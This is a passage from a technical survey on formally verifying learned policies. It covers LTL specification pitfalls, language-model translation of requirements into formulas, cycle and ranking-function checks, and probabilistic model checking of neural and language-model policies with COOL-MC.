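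Alur and colleagues also showed that no single scheme of average rewards works in every environment for G F goal, which requires endless return visits. For example, one policy might have a 90% chance of staying at the goal forever and a 10% chance of never reaching it, while another is certain to keep returning, but only once in a million steps. The second policy is more likely to satisfy the formula, but the first earns a higher average reward if time at the goal is rewarded. Alur and colleagues left open whether a scheme tailored to each environment's states and actions could succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives such a translation to average rewards, still without using the transition probabilities.

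Even a correct objective may be impossible to learn reliably. Yang and colleagues proved that a learning algorithm can be guaranteed to find a policy that is probably close to the best, after a number of samples fixed in advance, only if the formula can always be judged true or false within some fixed number of steps. "Up for the next 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always up" and "eventually at the goal" do not.

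Their argument uses two worlds that look alike. In both, the agent waits in a state with two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability p at each attempt, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The worlds differ only in which action is which. Repeating the right action reaches the goal with probability 1. Until the agent has seen itself leave the waiting state once, though, it can only guess. If p is one in a million, a thousand attempts give it less than a 0.1% chance of seeing that. In general, an algorithm that may be wrong with probability at most δ needs at least

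log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 5% this is about 2,300 when p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million when p is one in a million, so no fixed number is enough for every p. A deadline removes the problem, because when p is tiny even the best policy would almost never reach the goal in time, and guessing wrong costs next to nothing.

This theorem is about learning in an unknown environment. A verifier who has a model of the environment can still check F goal for a finished policy.

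Skalse and Abate identified requirements that are hard to express for a different reason. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which requires the agent to keep a return possible but not to make one. They call such tasks modal, because they concern what could happen and not only what does. They proved that for each modal task and each known environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies as the task does. But no single reward does so in every environment, unless the task only nominally depends on the environment.

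If a robot works in a building with a one-way door, a designer with a floor plan can penalise it for entering any room from which it can't return. If someone then moves the door, the penalties will apply to the wrong rooms. Skalse and Abate argue that listing those rooms by hand defeats the purpose of learning in an unknown environment. The objection is weaker in verification, where the checker has a model and can compute the list.

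LTL cannot express this requirement either, because it describes only what happens along a run. Computation tree logic, the non-probabilistic relative of PCTL, can express it because it has operators for "on some path" and "on every path". The checker must then consider every move the environment allows, not only those the policy makes.

### Formulas that miss the intention

A policy can satisfy a formula and still be useless or dangerous if the formula is wrong. The simplest mistake is to write only prohibitions. In a world where doing nothing is harmless, a policy that never acts satisfies every pure safety property. (CartPole is not such a world, because the pole falls over if nobody moves the cart.)

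Conditional rules have a subtler weakness. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must stay out of the conference room while it is busy:

G (busy → ¬conference)

If the simulator never marks the room as busy, the "if" condition is never true and every policy passes, including one that would enter during a meeting. Checking G ¬busy detects this problem. If that formula also holds, the policy passed only because the room was never busy, and the test needs runs in which the room is occupied.

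The brackets in G(busy → ¬conference) matter too. Manganaris and colleagues print the rule without them, as G busy → ¬conference. Their intention is clear, but by the usual convention G applies only to the proposition right after it. A program would parse the formula as "if the room is busy forever, the robot is not in it at the first step". A robot that starts in the corridor satisfies this formula even if it enters the busy room one step later.

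Step limits are another source of error. Testers often replace F goal with F≤n goal because a simulation has to stop somewhere. If n is too small, correct policies fail, as policy B does from cell 1 when n is 4. With "always", a limit can let an unsafe policy pass, since 200 safe steps don't show that step 201 is safe. A limit is a good specification when reaching the goal late counts as a failure. Otherwise, testers have to check whether an agent that violated the limit was stuck or merely slow.

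### Translating from ordinary language

Most people who know what a robot should do aren't trained to write formulas, so researchers have tried having language models write them. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of safety for language-model agents and call specification the bottleneck. They report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were semantically correct.

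Those figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The planning language is PDDL, in which a user describes objects, a starting situation and a goal, and a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions. The tasks were stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. To judge a translation, Zuo and colleagues turned it and a reference answer into graphs, filled in every fact that the goal implied, and tested whether the graphs matched.

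OpenAI's GPT-4o, without special training, produced correct descriptions 24.8% of the time, and Google's much smaller Gemma 2 27B reached 34.2% after training on the task. A planner could find a plan for 94.4% of GPT-4o's descriptions, but most of those plans solved a different problem from the one in the text. Some errors were matters of convention. The models often declared types for their objects although the task's definitions had none, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored these declarations.

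Newer results on the same benchmark are only somewhat better, though they come from a small model. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 60 Planetarium problems and up to two chances to repair each answer. It got 26.7% right, or 41.7% when the prompt included a worked example. With the example, for a fifth of the problems, the answer passed every automatic check but didn't match the reference. One of those checks was a language model critic. The researchers inspected 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13.

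Narrower tasks are easier. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) asked six models to translate only the goals that video-game testers had written, and all six exceeded 92%.

For LTL, the best recent accuracy rates are much higher than the Planetarium figures. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, ran each of two large commercial models once on three sets of English instructions. A translation counted as correct only if exactly the same runs satisfied it and the reference formula.

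| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Robot errands among numbered places and objects | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Sentences with deeply nested formulas | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Commands to a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% |

The nested sentences come from *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026), which found that success falls as formulas grow larger and more deeply nested. The length of the English sentence had a less consistent effect. So the 24.8% to 34.2% range no longer describes language models in general, but about a quarter of the complicated formulas still come out wrong.

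These errors are hard to spot because the output looks right. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a specialised translator whose formulas were well formed 93.7% of the time but had the intended meaning 27.8% of the time. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) gives the example of a requirement that only the user who started a call may talk and the others can only listen. The models often wrote a rule for the talker and left out the listeners, or the reverse.

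If a formula states only half of a requirement, a checker will verify that half correctly and report a pass. One precaution is to try the formula on a few runs whose verdict is already known before applying it to a policy. For the call, these would include a run in which a listener starts to talk. For the corridor, they would include the run 2, 1, 2, 1 repeated forever, which satisfies G ¬pit but violates ¬pit U goal.

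## Reaching the goal from every start state, and avoiding cycles

Policy A never reaches the goal from cells 1 and 2 because it gets stuck in a cycle. Suppose a world has finitely many states and is deterministic (an action in a given state always has the same result), and the policy is memoryless (its action depends only on the current state). Then a run can miss the goal only by entering a cycle or stopping somewhere else, so F goal, a statement about endless runs, can be checked on a finite graph.

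### Cycles and dead ends

The policy graph has a point for each state and an arrow from that state to the one the policy's action leads to. It leaves out moves that the environment allows but the policy never makes. Only the states that a run can reach from the start set matter, and a run stops if it reaches the goal. A dead end is a non-goal state with no arrow out of it, such as the pit or a state for which the policy has no action.

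A policy reaches the goal from every start state exactly when its reachable policy graph has no cycles or dead ends outside the goal.

A run that enters a cycle repeats it forever, because the same state always leads to the same next state, and a run that enters a dead end stops there, so neither reaches the goal. Conversely, suppose the reachable graph has no cycles or dead ends. Then a run cannot stop before the goal or visit a non-goal state twice, so if the graph has n non-goal states, the run must reach the goal within n steps. The corridor has five non-goal states, and policy B's run from cell 1 visits all of them.

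*Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) gives a criterion for policies that permit several moves in one state. Such a policy solves a problem if and only if it is closed, safe and acyclic. A closed policy has a move in every non-goal state it reaches, provided the goal is still attainable from that state. A safe policy never enters a state from which no sequence of moves could reach the goal. An acyclic policy cannot produce an infinite run.

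### Ranking functions

A ranking function gives each reachable state a whole number, zero or greater, so that every non-goal state has an arrow to a state with a lower number. For policy B, 6 minus the cell number works, since the values along its longest run are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Policy A has no ranking function because cells 1 and 2 would each need a higher number than the other. If runs started only in cells 3, 4 and 5, though, the same function would work for policy A.

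A ranking function exists exactly when the policy reaches the goal from every start. A ranking function rules out cycles, because its value would have to be lower after one lap than before. Conversely, if the policy always reaches the goal, the number of steps remaining is a ranking function. The values must be whole numbers, or at least fall by some fixed minimum at each step, because a sequence such as 1, ½, ¼ can fall forever.

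Bonet and Geffner note that acyclicity is not a local property. Policy A shows why, since neither of its two arrows is wrong by itself. A ranking function makes the check local, because it lets a tester examine each arrow separately without following any runs.

### A depth-first check

A program can also check the graph without a ranking function. It follows the arrows from a start state and marks each state it visits as "on the path".

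- If it meets a state that is already on the path, it has found a cycle.
- If it meets a non-goal state with no arrow, it has found a dead end.
- If it meets the goal or a state marked "done", it marks the whole path "done" and moves to the next unmarked start state.

The policy passes if the program checks every start state without finding a counterexample. For policy A, the walk from cell 1 goes to cell 2 and back to cell 1, which is a counterexample. For policy B, the walk from cell 1 covers every cell, so the check ends after five queries to the policy.

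The program queries the policy once per state, so its running time and memory use grow in proportion to the number of reachable states. Simulating the policy separately from each start state can be far slower. In a single chain of a million states, it would take about 500 billion steps instead of a million.

### Slips, closed components and strong-cyclic policies

On the slippery floor, 10% of moves fail, so every cell gains an arrow back to itself. Policy B's graph now has five cycles, but the policy still reaches the goal with probability 1. The test therefore has to distinguish cycles that a run can leave from those it can't.

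A closed component is a group of states that no arrow leaves and in which every state can be reached from every other. Under policy A, cells 1 and 2 form one. Under policy B, each of cells 1 to 5 has an arrow onwards, so the only closed component a run can reach is the goal. In a finite world with fixed probabilities, a policy reaches the goal with probability 1 exactly when its reachable graph has no closed component outside the goal. (A dead end counts as a closed component with one state.)

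This is because, without such a component, every reachable state has some path to the goal. Policy B has at least a 59% chance (0.9 to the power 5) of reaching the goal within five steps from any cell. Its chance of missing the goal is therefore at most 41% in any block of five steps, and at most about 1 in 7,500 over ten blocks in a row. That chance approaches zero as the number of blocks increases.

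A slightly more elaborate depth-first search finds all the closed components in time proportional to the number of states and arrows. Ranking functions also carry over if their value has to fall only on average. Under policy B, 6 minus the cell number falls by an average of 0.9 per step, so a run from cell 1 takes an average of 5/0.9, or about 5.6, steps.

Researchers in automated planning often leave out the probabilities and list only the possible outcomes of each action. They call a policy strong-cyclic if it has an action for every non-goal state it can lead to and can still reach a goal from each of those states. *Policy-Space Search* (Messa and Pereira, 2024) illustrates the definition with two policies that differ in one action. Both contain a harmless cycle, in which an action either reaches the goal or leads to a state from which the agent returns to try again. One of the policies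 is faulty because two other states lead only to each other. Changing the action in one of those two states repairs it, just as stepping right from cell 2 would repair policy A.

The definition assumes a fair environment, in which any outcome that remains possible eventually occurs. This assumption is reasonable for independent slips, but not for a robot with a jammed wheel or a Go opponent who chooses the worst outcome every time.

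Ameloot and Van den Bussche (2015), in *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning*, use a stricter condition that covers these cases. They build layers of states, starting with the goal. Each new layer adds the states that have an action whose possible outcomes all lie in earlier layers. The layer number is a ranking function because taking such an action lowers it, whatever the outcome. On the slippery floor, no cell except the goal joins a layer, because any move from cell 5 may slip.

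They also studied a very simple learner that picks an arbitrary new action whenever it revisits a state before reaching its reward. They proved that it eventually settles on a fixed policy if every state belongs to a layer and the learner doesn't neglect any option forever. It would fail on a slippery floor, because each slip counts as a revisit and makes the learner replace a move that may have been correct.

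### From one world to a class of problems

A planning policy is often meant to solve every problem of a certain kind, however large. In Blocksworld, a gripper moves blocks between stacks, and one task is to clear everything off a chosen block x. Each number and arrangement of blocks gives a different policy graph, so no finite check can cover them all.

A general policy for clearing a block x can use two features of a state: n, the number of blocks above x, and H, which is 1 if the gripper is holding a block and 0 otherwise. If the gripper is empty and n is above zero, the policy picks up a block from above x. If the gripper is holding a block, the policy puts it down somewhere that leaves n unchanged. Each step lowers 2n + H by exactly 1, so it serves as a single ranking function for every possible stack. Bonet and Geffner show that letting the second rule change n would be enough to break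 this, because the policy could then pick up a block and put it back forever.

Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, built these conditions into the learning itself. Their program generates a large pool of candidate features and lists every reachable state of a few small training problems. A constraint solver then chooses which features to use and which moves to label "good", under constraints that include the following:

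- Every non-goal state from which the goal is attainable has at least one good move.
- Each state has a number, and every good move leads to a state with a lower number.
- No good move leads to a state from which the goal is unattainable.
- If two moves change the chosen features in the same way, either both are good or neither is.

The second constraint requires a ranking function. The fourth turns a list of moves into rules that also apply to problems outside the training set. The solver looks for the solution with the simplest features.

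The researchers proved that a solution exists exactly when some policy built from the pool solves the training problems from every reachable state where success is still possible. The start probabilities that let policy A score well therefore don't matter. But the guarantee covers only the training problems, and for larger ones the researchers proved the learned policies correct by hand. One Blocksworld policy, learned from five blocks, solved all 100 test problems with 10 to 30 blocks.

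The method needs every state of its training problems, so the problems have to be small. Bonet and Geffner's 2025 method learns from sample plans instead, and guarantees acyclicity through the form of the rules. One example is a robot that carries balls from room A to room B. No rule increases the number of balls in room A, so that number can change only finitely often. The number of balls in the robot's grippers rises only when the robot takes one from room A, so it must eventually stop changing too. The robot leaves room A only when it is holding a ball and leaves room B only when it is holding none, so it cannot keep travelling once both numbers have stopped changing. The argument works for any number of balls.

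Learned policies solved all the training problems in 20 of the 34 kinds of planning problem tried. On much larger problems, the policy alone solved every test in 10 of the 14 kinds reported. In the other four, some states had no suitable single move, so the policy needed a short search to continue. Even with this search, it solved only 41.7% of the tests in one of the four, Childsnack. Policies of this form cannot cycle, whatever the size of the problem, so one that fails without search must have reached a state where it has no move or from which the goal is unreachable.

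In *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains*, Hofmann and Geffner (2024) extended the earlier approach to actions with uncertain outcomes and proved the resulting policies correct in some domains.

### Neural policies, with and without a ban on revisits

Neural networks can handle larger problems, but they come without such proofs. In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022) trained graph neural networks, which process objects and the relations between them, to give each state s a value V(s). The policy moves to the neighbouring state with the lowest value. Training penalised the network whenever V(s) was less than 1 plus the lowest value among the neighbours of s. If the penalty fell to zero and the goal states had suitable values, V would be a ranking function, but only for the states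 in training.

Each policy was tested on larger problems in two ways. In the first, the policy always moved to the best neighbouring state according to V. In the second, a program recorded the visited states, and the policy chose the best neighbour it had not yet visited.

| Type of problem | Problems | Solved with the ban | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, Delivery, Gripper and Miconic | 171 | 171 | 171 |
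| Visitall (visit the cells of a grid) | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Spanner (collect tools along a corridor) | 41 | 30 | 24 |
| Reward (collect items on a grid) | 15 | 11 | 3 |
| Logistics (move packages by truck and plane) | 28 | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 269 | 243 | 209 |

These problems had no dead ends, so by the theorem every failure without the ban was a cycle or a run that hit the limit of 1,000 steps. A variant that trained V to equal the exact shortest distance to the goal did worse, solving 165 problems without the ban and none of the 20 in Blocks. Shortest solutions are hard to compute in Blocks, whereas a ranking function only has to decrease at each step.

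Results in Logistics show that a ban on cycles can hide serious flaws in a policy. With the ban, the policy took a total of 3,665 steps on the 15 solved problems with known optimal plans, which required only 377. The network could not represent facts such as which city a package in a truck is in. When the researchers added such facts to the states, the policy solved all 28 problems with the ban but only 4 without it.

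Scores have improved a lot since 2022, but researchers still ban policies from returning to visited states during testing. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) combined a graph network with a short lookahead search. The resulting policies solved 668 of 900 competition problems, compared with 586 for LAMA, an established planner. In Blocksworld, they trained on at most 20 blocks and solved all 90 problems, the largest of which had 488 blocks. The ban applied throughout testing, so the 668 is a score for the policy and the ban together.

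Other recent work tests how far learned policies generalise. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2025) describes a way to choose between trained policies by testing them on increasingly large problems until the success rate is no longer informative. *GADAR* (2026) introduces a single policy that acts without search in kinds of problem that were not in its training. A general proof is harder to find for a wider class of problems because it has to cover all of them.

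In a finite world, a ban on revisiting cells guarantees that every run ends, but not that it ends at the goal. Suppose we impose this ban on policy A. From cell 2 it steps left to cell 1, where its usual move is now forbidden. Two moves remain, the jump to cell 3 and the step left into the pit, and policy A's table doesn't rank them. The policy could therefore step into the pit, whereas without the ban it would have looped harmlessly.

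If the deployed system will include the ban on revisiting states, it is reasonable to test the policy with it. The system then has to recognise visited states exactly, which is easy for a planning program but hard for a robot whose sensor readings vary even when the state is the same. Testing the policy without the ban as well, as Ståhlberg and colleagues did, shows how much of the success depends on the ban.

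Random choice can hide cycles in a similar way. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that policies that choose at random can eventually escape a cycle. If a policy gives every available move some chance and the world has no dead ends, it reaches the goal with probability 1, however bad it is. If policy A stepped right from cell 2 once in every hundred visits, it would pass the qualitative test but take about 200 steps on average to leave cells 1 and 2. A step limit is a more useful test for such policies.

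### Tasks and agents for which repetition is correct

A robot that must keep visiting two offices has no final goal, and in a finite world any endless run has to revisit states, so the check must distinguish acceptable cycles from bad ones. For a memoryless policy in a deterministic world, every reachable cycle must contain both offices, and there must be no dead ends. If the corridor task were to keep visiting cells 1 and 2, policy A would be correct from both cells and policy B would be wrong. A ranking function for a patrol counts down to the next office due and restarts after each visit.

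A policy with memory can revisit a cell without being stuck in a loop. Suppose an inspection robot starts in cell 2, must check cell 1 before going to the goal, and remembers whether it has done so. Its correct run is 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. The robot visits cell 2 twice, stepping left the first time and right the second. A checker that treated the repeated cell as proof of an endless loop would reject this correct policy.

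If an agent has memory, we can treat its cell and memory contents together as the state. The theorem applies to these pairs if the memory can take only finitely many values. It fails with unlimited memory, because an agent that counts its steps could move back and forth between two cells forever without repeating a pair. A repeated observation is even weaker evidence of a cycle, since two different rooms can look the same.

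### Searching for a lasso in neural agents

A lasso is a run that leads into a loop. A single lasso that never reaches the goal refutes F goal (the property that every run eventually reaches the goal), so a checker can look for one without exploring every state. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) describes using verification to reject trained navigation policies that could collide or loop forever. Experiments on a real robot confirmed that the rejected policies were flawed.

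Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, search for lassos in recurrent neural networks, which carry a list of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next. A lasso must return to an earlier environment state with the same hidden state as before. The researchers write the network and the environment as linear constraints, some with yes-or-no variables, and a solver looks for a run that satisfies them. An over-approximation can't show that a lasso exists, because enlarged sets of states can overlap even when no real run returns to an earlier state.

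Their pseudocode is looser than their definition. It computes the set of non-goal states that runs can occupy after each number of steps, and it reports a violation if any two of these sets overlap. Policy B would fail that test, because cell 3 is a start cell and a run from cell 2 also reaches it after one step. A cycle requires both visits to be on the same run, so users should replay any reported cycle before believing it.

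The search is also slow. One experiment tested whether a pendulum eventually swings close to upright, using four definitions of "close". For a network with two recurrent layers of ten units each, the check exceeded its 10,000-second limit in three of the four cases, although it covered only 20 steps.

If the search finds no lasso, the policy may still fail, because the loop may be longer than the search depth or the agent may circle forever without returning to exactly the same state. Hosseini and colleagues prove success by checking that every run reaches the goal within a fixed number of steps. To prove failure without an exact repeat, they look for a region that contains every run and excludes the goal, much like a closed component. They also proved that no algorithm can settle every question of this kind about runs of unlimited length.

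## Checking every reachable state in small worlds

A depth-first search through the transitions possible under a policy shows whether a run can get stuck. If moves have random outcomes, a program can also record the probability of each transition and calculate how likely a run is to reach the goal, miss a deadline or enter a dangerous state. Computer scientists call this probabilistic model checking.

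### Building the Markov chain

The program needs the policy and a Markov decision process that describes the environment. It then works as follows:

1. Start a list with the initial state.
2. Take a state from the list and ask the policy for its action there.
3. Look up the states that this action can lead to, and record an arrow to each one with its probability.
4. Add any new states to the list.
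5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

The result is a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state and no choices remain. Researchers call it the induced chain because the policy and the environment determine it. It contains only the states that the policy reaches.

On the slippery floor, each move fails with probability 0.1. If policy B starts in cell 4, it chooses "right", which leads to cell 5 with probability 0.9 and leaves the agent in cell 4 with probability 0.1. Cell 5 is new, so the program looks up the policy's action there too and records transitions to cell 6 (0.9) and back to cell 5 (0.1). Cell 6 is the goal, so the chain is complete with three states.

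Now let pₖ(c) be the probability of reaching the goal from cell c within k steps. It is always 1 at the goal, and p₀ is 0 everywhere else. For cells 4 and 5,

pₖ(c) = 0.9 × pₖ₋₁(c + 1) + 0.1 × pₖ₋₁(c)

| Steps allowed | From cell 5 | From cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.972 |

The last entry, for example, is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.81.

Without a deadline, the subscripts disappear and the program has to solve equations. For cell 5, p = 0.9 + 0.1p, so p = 1. Under policy A, the equations for cells 1 and 2 require only that the two probabilities be equal, so 1 would satisfy them as well as 0. A checker therefore first searches the graph for states with no path to the goal and sets their probability to 0.

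*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects trained policies to Storm, a widely used program for these calculations. The user describes the environment in the PRISM language, where each command consists of a condition, an action and the probabilities of its results. COOL-MC queries the policy without analysing its weights, so it can check a neural network of any size.

### Case studies in medicine and maintenance

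Three case studies from 2026 applied COOL-MC to networks trained by reinforcement learning. In each case, the full model was small enough for Storm to compute the best result any policy could achieve.

| | Sepsis treatment | Bridge maintenance | Platelet stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| States in the full model | 717 | 156,579 | 1,684,220 |
| Transitions in the full model | 112,821 | 50,915,203 | 20,369,593 |
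| States in the induced chain | 717 | 27,856 | 5,209 |
| Transitions in the induced chain | 35,045 | 227,468 | 41,987 |
| Event | patient survives | a bridge fails within 20 years | stock runs out within 200 steps |
| Probability under the trained policy | 87.51% | 3.55% | 2.9% |
| Best possible probability | 87.51% | 0 | about 3 in 10 billion |

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used a public benchmark based on about 17,000 intensive-care records. Each clinical state represents a cluster of similar patients, and the policy chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, so the average return without discounting equals the probability of survival. Model checking computed this probability exactly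 and showed that no policy can exceed it in this model. This is unsurprising because training began by copying an optimal policy that Storm had computed.

The model starts with a patient drawn at random from the recorded admissions, so one group could fare badly despite the 87.51% figure, just as policy A's failures were missed with random starts. Questions about the course of treatment gave information that the return did not. For example, 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving either treatment, and 54.1% at some point receive the maximum dose of fluids without the other drugs.

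Gross also cut off each of the network's 47 inputs in turn, rebuilt the chain and recalculated survival. Survival fell most without the input for how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. A second method ranked this input as the most important in 93.4% of states. The policy seems to choose the next dose mainly from the last one, which could work badly for patients whose earlier doses did not reflect their condition. The original chain could not have revealed this. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) points out that two policies with identical induced chains cannot be told apart by observation, even though their networks may rely on different inputs.

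*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) models three bridges whose condition ranges from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). Each year the policy chooses maintenance for each bridge from a shared budget that refills every four years. The agent earns up to 1 point for each year without a failure, minus a penalty for maintenance. The wear probabilities are largely artificial, so the 3.55% figure is weak evidence about real bridges. But the policy does fall short in its own model, where another policy could avoid every failure within the same budget.

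Gross then tested whether the policy neglects the bridges near the end of the 20 years by feeding the network a false date that always fell in the last four years. The failure probability rose to 7.5%. This happens because the last step earns 0 whether or not a bridge fails, and damage that would cause a failure in year 21 does not reduce the agent's reward. The average return does not reflect this neglect because it also excludes everything after year 20. The bridges' conditions also influenced the policy unevenly. When only bridge 3 was in poor condition, its condition ranked sixth among the seven inputs in influence on the policy's choice.

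The platelet study, also titled *COOL-MC* (2026), modelled orders at a Dutch blood bank. The policy's best average reward in training was −47.13, which combines the costs of shortage and waste and doesn't show how often the bank runs out. In the chain, that risk was 2.9% within 200 steps, or 100 days. The probability of running out without stock first falling below five units was 1.5%, so about half of all stockouts come without that warning. A policy optimised only to avoid running out would have the lowest possible risk, but it might waste far more platelets.

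### Language models in the policy's place

Because COOL-MC only queries the policy, a language model can replace the network. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) did this in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. One program turns the state into a prompt, the model answers, and a second program extracts an action from the answer or uses a default if it finds none. The result applies to the combination of both programs and the model, so changing the prompt creates a different policy.

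They used three small worlds:

- In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice with four holes. The prompt listed the positions of the start, the goal and the holes, and warned that a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways.
- In Taxi, the prompt gave the car's position and remaining fuel, and told the model to avoid running out by reaching the petrol station, whose coordinates it stated.
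- In the stock market, the prompt gave the prices, the cash and the shares held. The model had to buy, sell or hold, with the aim of growing its capital to 50 without going bankrupt.

Each prompt asked for only the name of the action. The models were small and open, with 1.5 billion to about 7 billion parameters, and ran on a single local machine. The table gives the probability of the bad outcome in each world.

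| Policy | Falls into the water | Runs out of fuel | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 0 | no result within 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Network trained by reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

Mistral's policy fails on Frozen Lake despite its score of 0, because it never reaches the goal. Its chain has only four states, and the goal is six moves from the start. The only way to stay within four cells without risking a hole is to answer "up" in every cell of the top row, where the agent slides left and right forever. The trained network's 0.18 is about as low as possible for a policy that heads for the goal. The zeros in the stock market are also weak evidence of skill, because a trader who never buys can't go bankrupt.

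The Taxi comparison is uneven too. The trained network also had to carry passengers, while the language models only had to find fuel. Two of DeepSeek's answers were invalid, so the default action replaced them. Gross and colleagues wanted to show that such checks are feasible and did not try to find the best prompts. The scores are for small models from 2025 and don't indicate what current language models can do.

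Newer and much larger models did far better on a related task. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro the PRISM description and the property, and asked them to write all the weights of a small policy network as numbers, without any training. Storm then checked each network. In versions of the same three worlds, all 18 networks achieved the best possible probability at the first attempt. The language models only designed the networks, so these results don't show how well the language models would choose actions step by step.

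One of the later tests shows that a policy can choose optimal actions in most states and still violate a requirement. A taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. DeepSeek's first network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. Gross then gave DeepSeek a list of the states where the network was wrong. The revised network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but met the requirement with probability 0. The percentages include states that the taxi never visits, and a few errors on its route are enough to violate the requirement. After DeepSeek saw the result of the model check, its next version met the requirement again.

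A model check also does not cover anything that happens after the property is settled. Six networks completed two taxi jobs with certainty, but when Gross extended the task to three jobs, two of the six networks completed the third job with probability 0.

### Too many states

The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as state explosion. Gross and colleagues measured it in a world where an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on an n × n grid. The three objects have two coordinates each, which makes n⁶ combinations, and the induced chain had exactly that many states. It had 1,000,000 states for n = 10 and 1,771,561 for n = 11. For n = 12 it had 2,985,984, and the check failed on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

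Following a single policy removed few states in this world because the obstacles wander everywhere regardless of what the agent does. The full 10 × 10 model had 1,077,628 states, only slightly more than the policy's chain, but four times as many transitions. In the much less random Taxi world, following the policy reduced the number of states from 8,576 to 252. The reduction therefore depends on how much of the world the policy controls.

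Coarser variables make the model smaller. Reducing the bridges' ten condition levels to three would cut the combinations of conditions from 1,000 to 27. But each coarse level would group bridges with different failure risks, so the calculated probability would be approximate. Gross found that the policy didn't need all ten levels for bridge 1, since its failure probability stayed at about 3.5% when the network received only three. That test kept all ten levels in the environment, so it doesn't show that a coarser model would be accurate.

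### An environment someone has to write down

The calculated probability applies only to the model, where it is exact apart from small numerical errors. The sepsis benchmark reflects treatment between 2001 and 2012, and its creators warn against using it to guide medical practice. COOL-MC can also check a policy in a different model from the one used for training, but it doesn't verify that the two models match.

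Qualitative properties depend only on which moves are possible, so a user can check them without knowing the probabilities. These checks don't show how likely a policy is to meet a deadline or how large a risk is, because those answers depend on the probabilities. For example, if moves in the corridor fail 20% of the time instead of 10%, policy B's chance of reaching the goal from cell 4 within three steps falls from 97.2% to 89.6%.

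### Policies that choose at random

A policy that picks actions at random still induces a Markov chain. To build it, Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, follow every action that has a positive probability and multiply that probability by the probability of each outcome. If policy B stepped right from cell 4 half the time and jumped the other half, the chain would have arrows to cells 5 and 6 with probability 0.45 each.

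A faster alternative is to follow only the most likely action, but this can give the wrong answer. In a game where a climber must dodge falling objects, this shortcut took 146 seconds, produced 8,192 states and gave a collision probability of 0. The full calculation took 1,313 seconds, produced 40,960 states and gave a collision probability of 1. In the obstacle world, on a smaller grid, the full calculation took 1,325 seconds instead of 1.5, and the probability stayed at 0.84.

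Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb fixed the language models' random seeds so that each prompt always got the same answer. This may not work for cloud-hosted models, whose answers can vary even on settings that should remove randomness. A tester could store the first answer for each state and reuse it, but the result would then apply to the stored answers and not to the model.

The same three researchers modeled the randomness directly in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025). They treat each partial text as a state and each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as an arrow. To keep the chain manageable, they follow only the most likely tokens and send the remaining probability to a state that ends the run. If three tokens cover 90% of the probability at each step, ten steps produce 59,049 texts that together cover only 35% of the probability (0.9 to the power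 10). Even if none of these texts is harmful, the chance of a harmful text could be as high as 65%.

### Policies with memory

Treating memory as part of the state, as in the search for cycles, also works here, but it increases the number of states, most of all when the agent remembers its whole run. Frozen Lake has 17 states, but each move can have up to three outcomes, so 12 moves can produce as many as 531,441 histories, each of which needs its own prompt. DeepSeek-R1 took more than four hours to answer for the 17 states alone.

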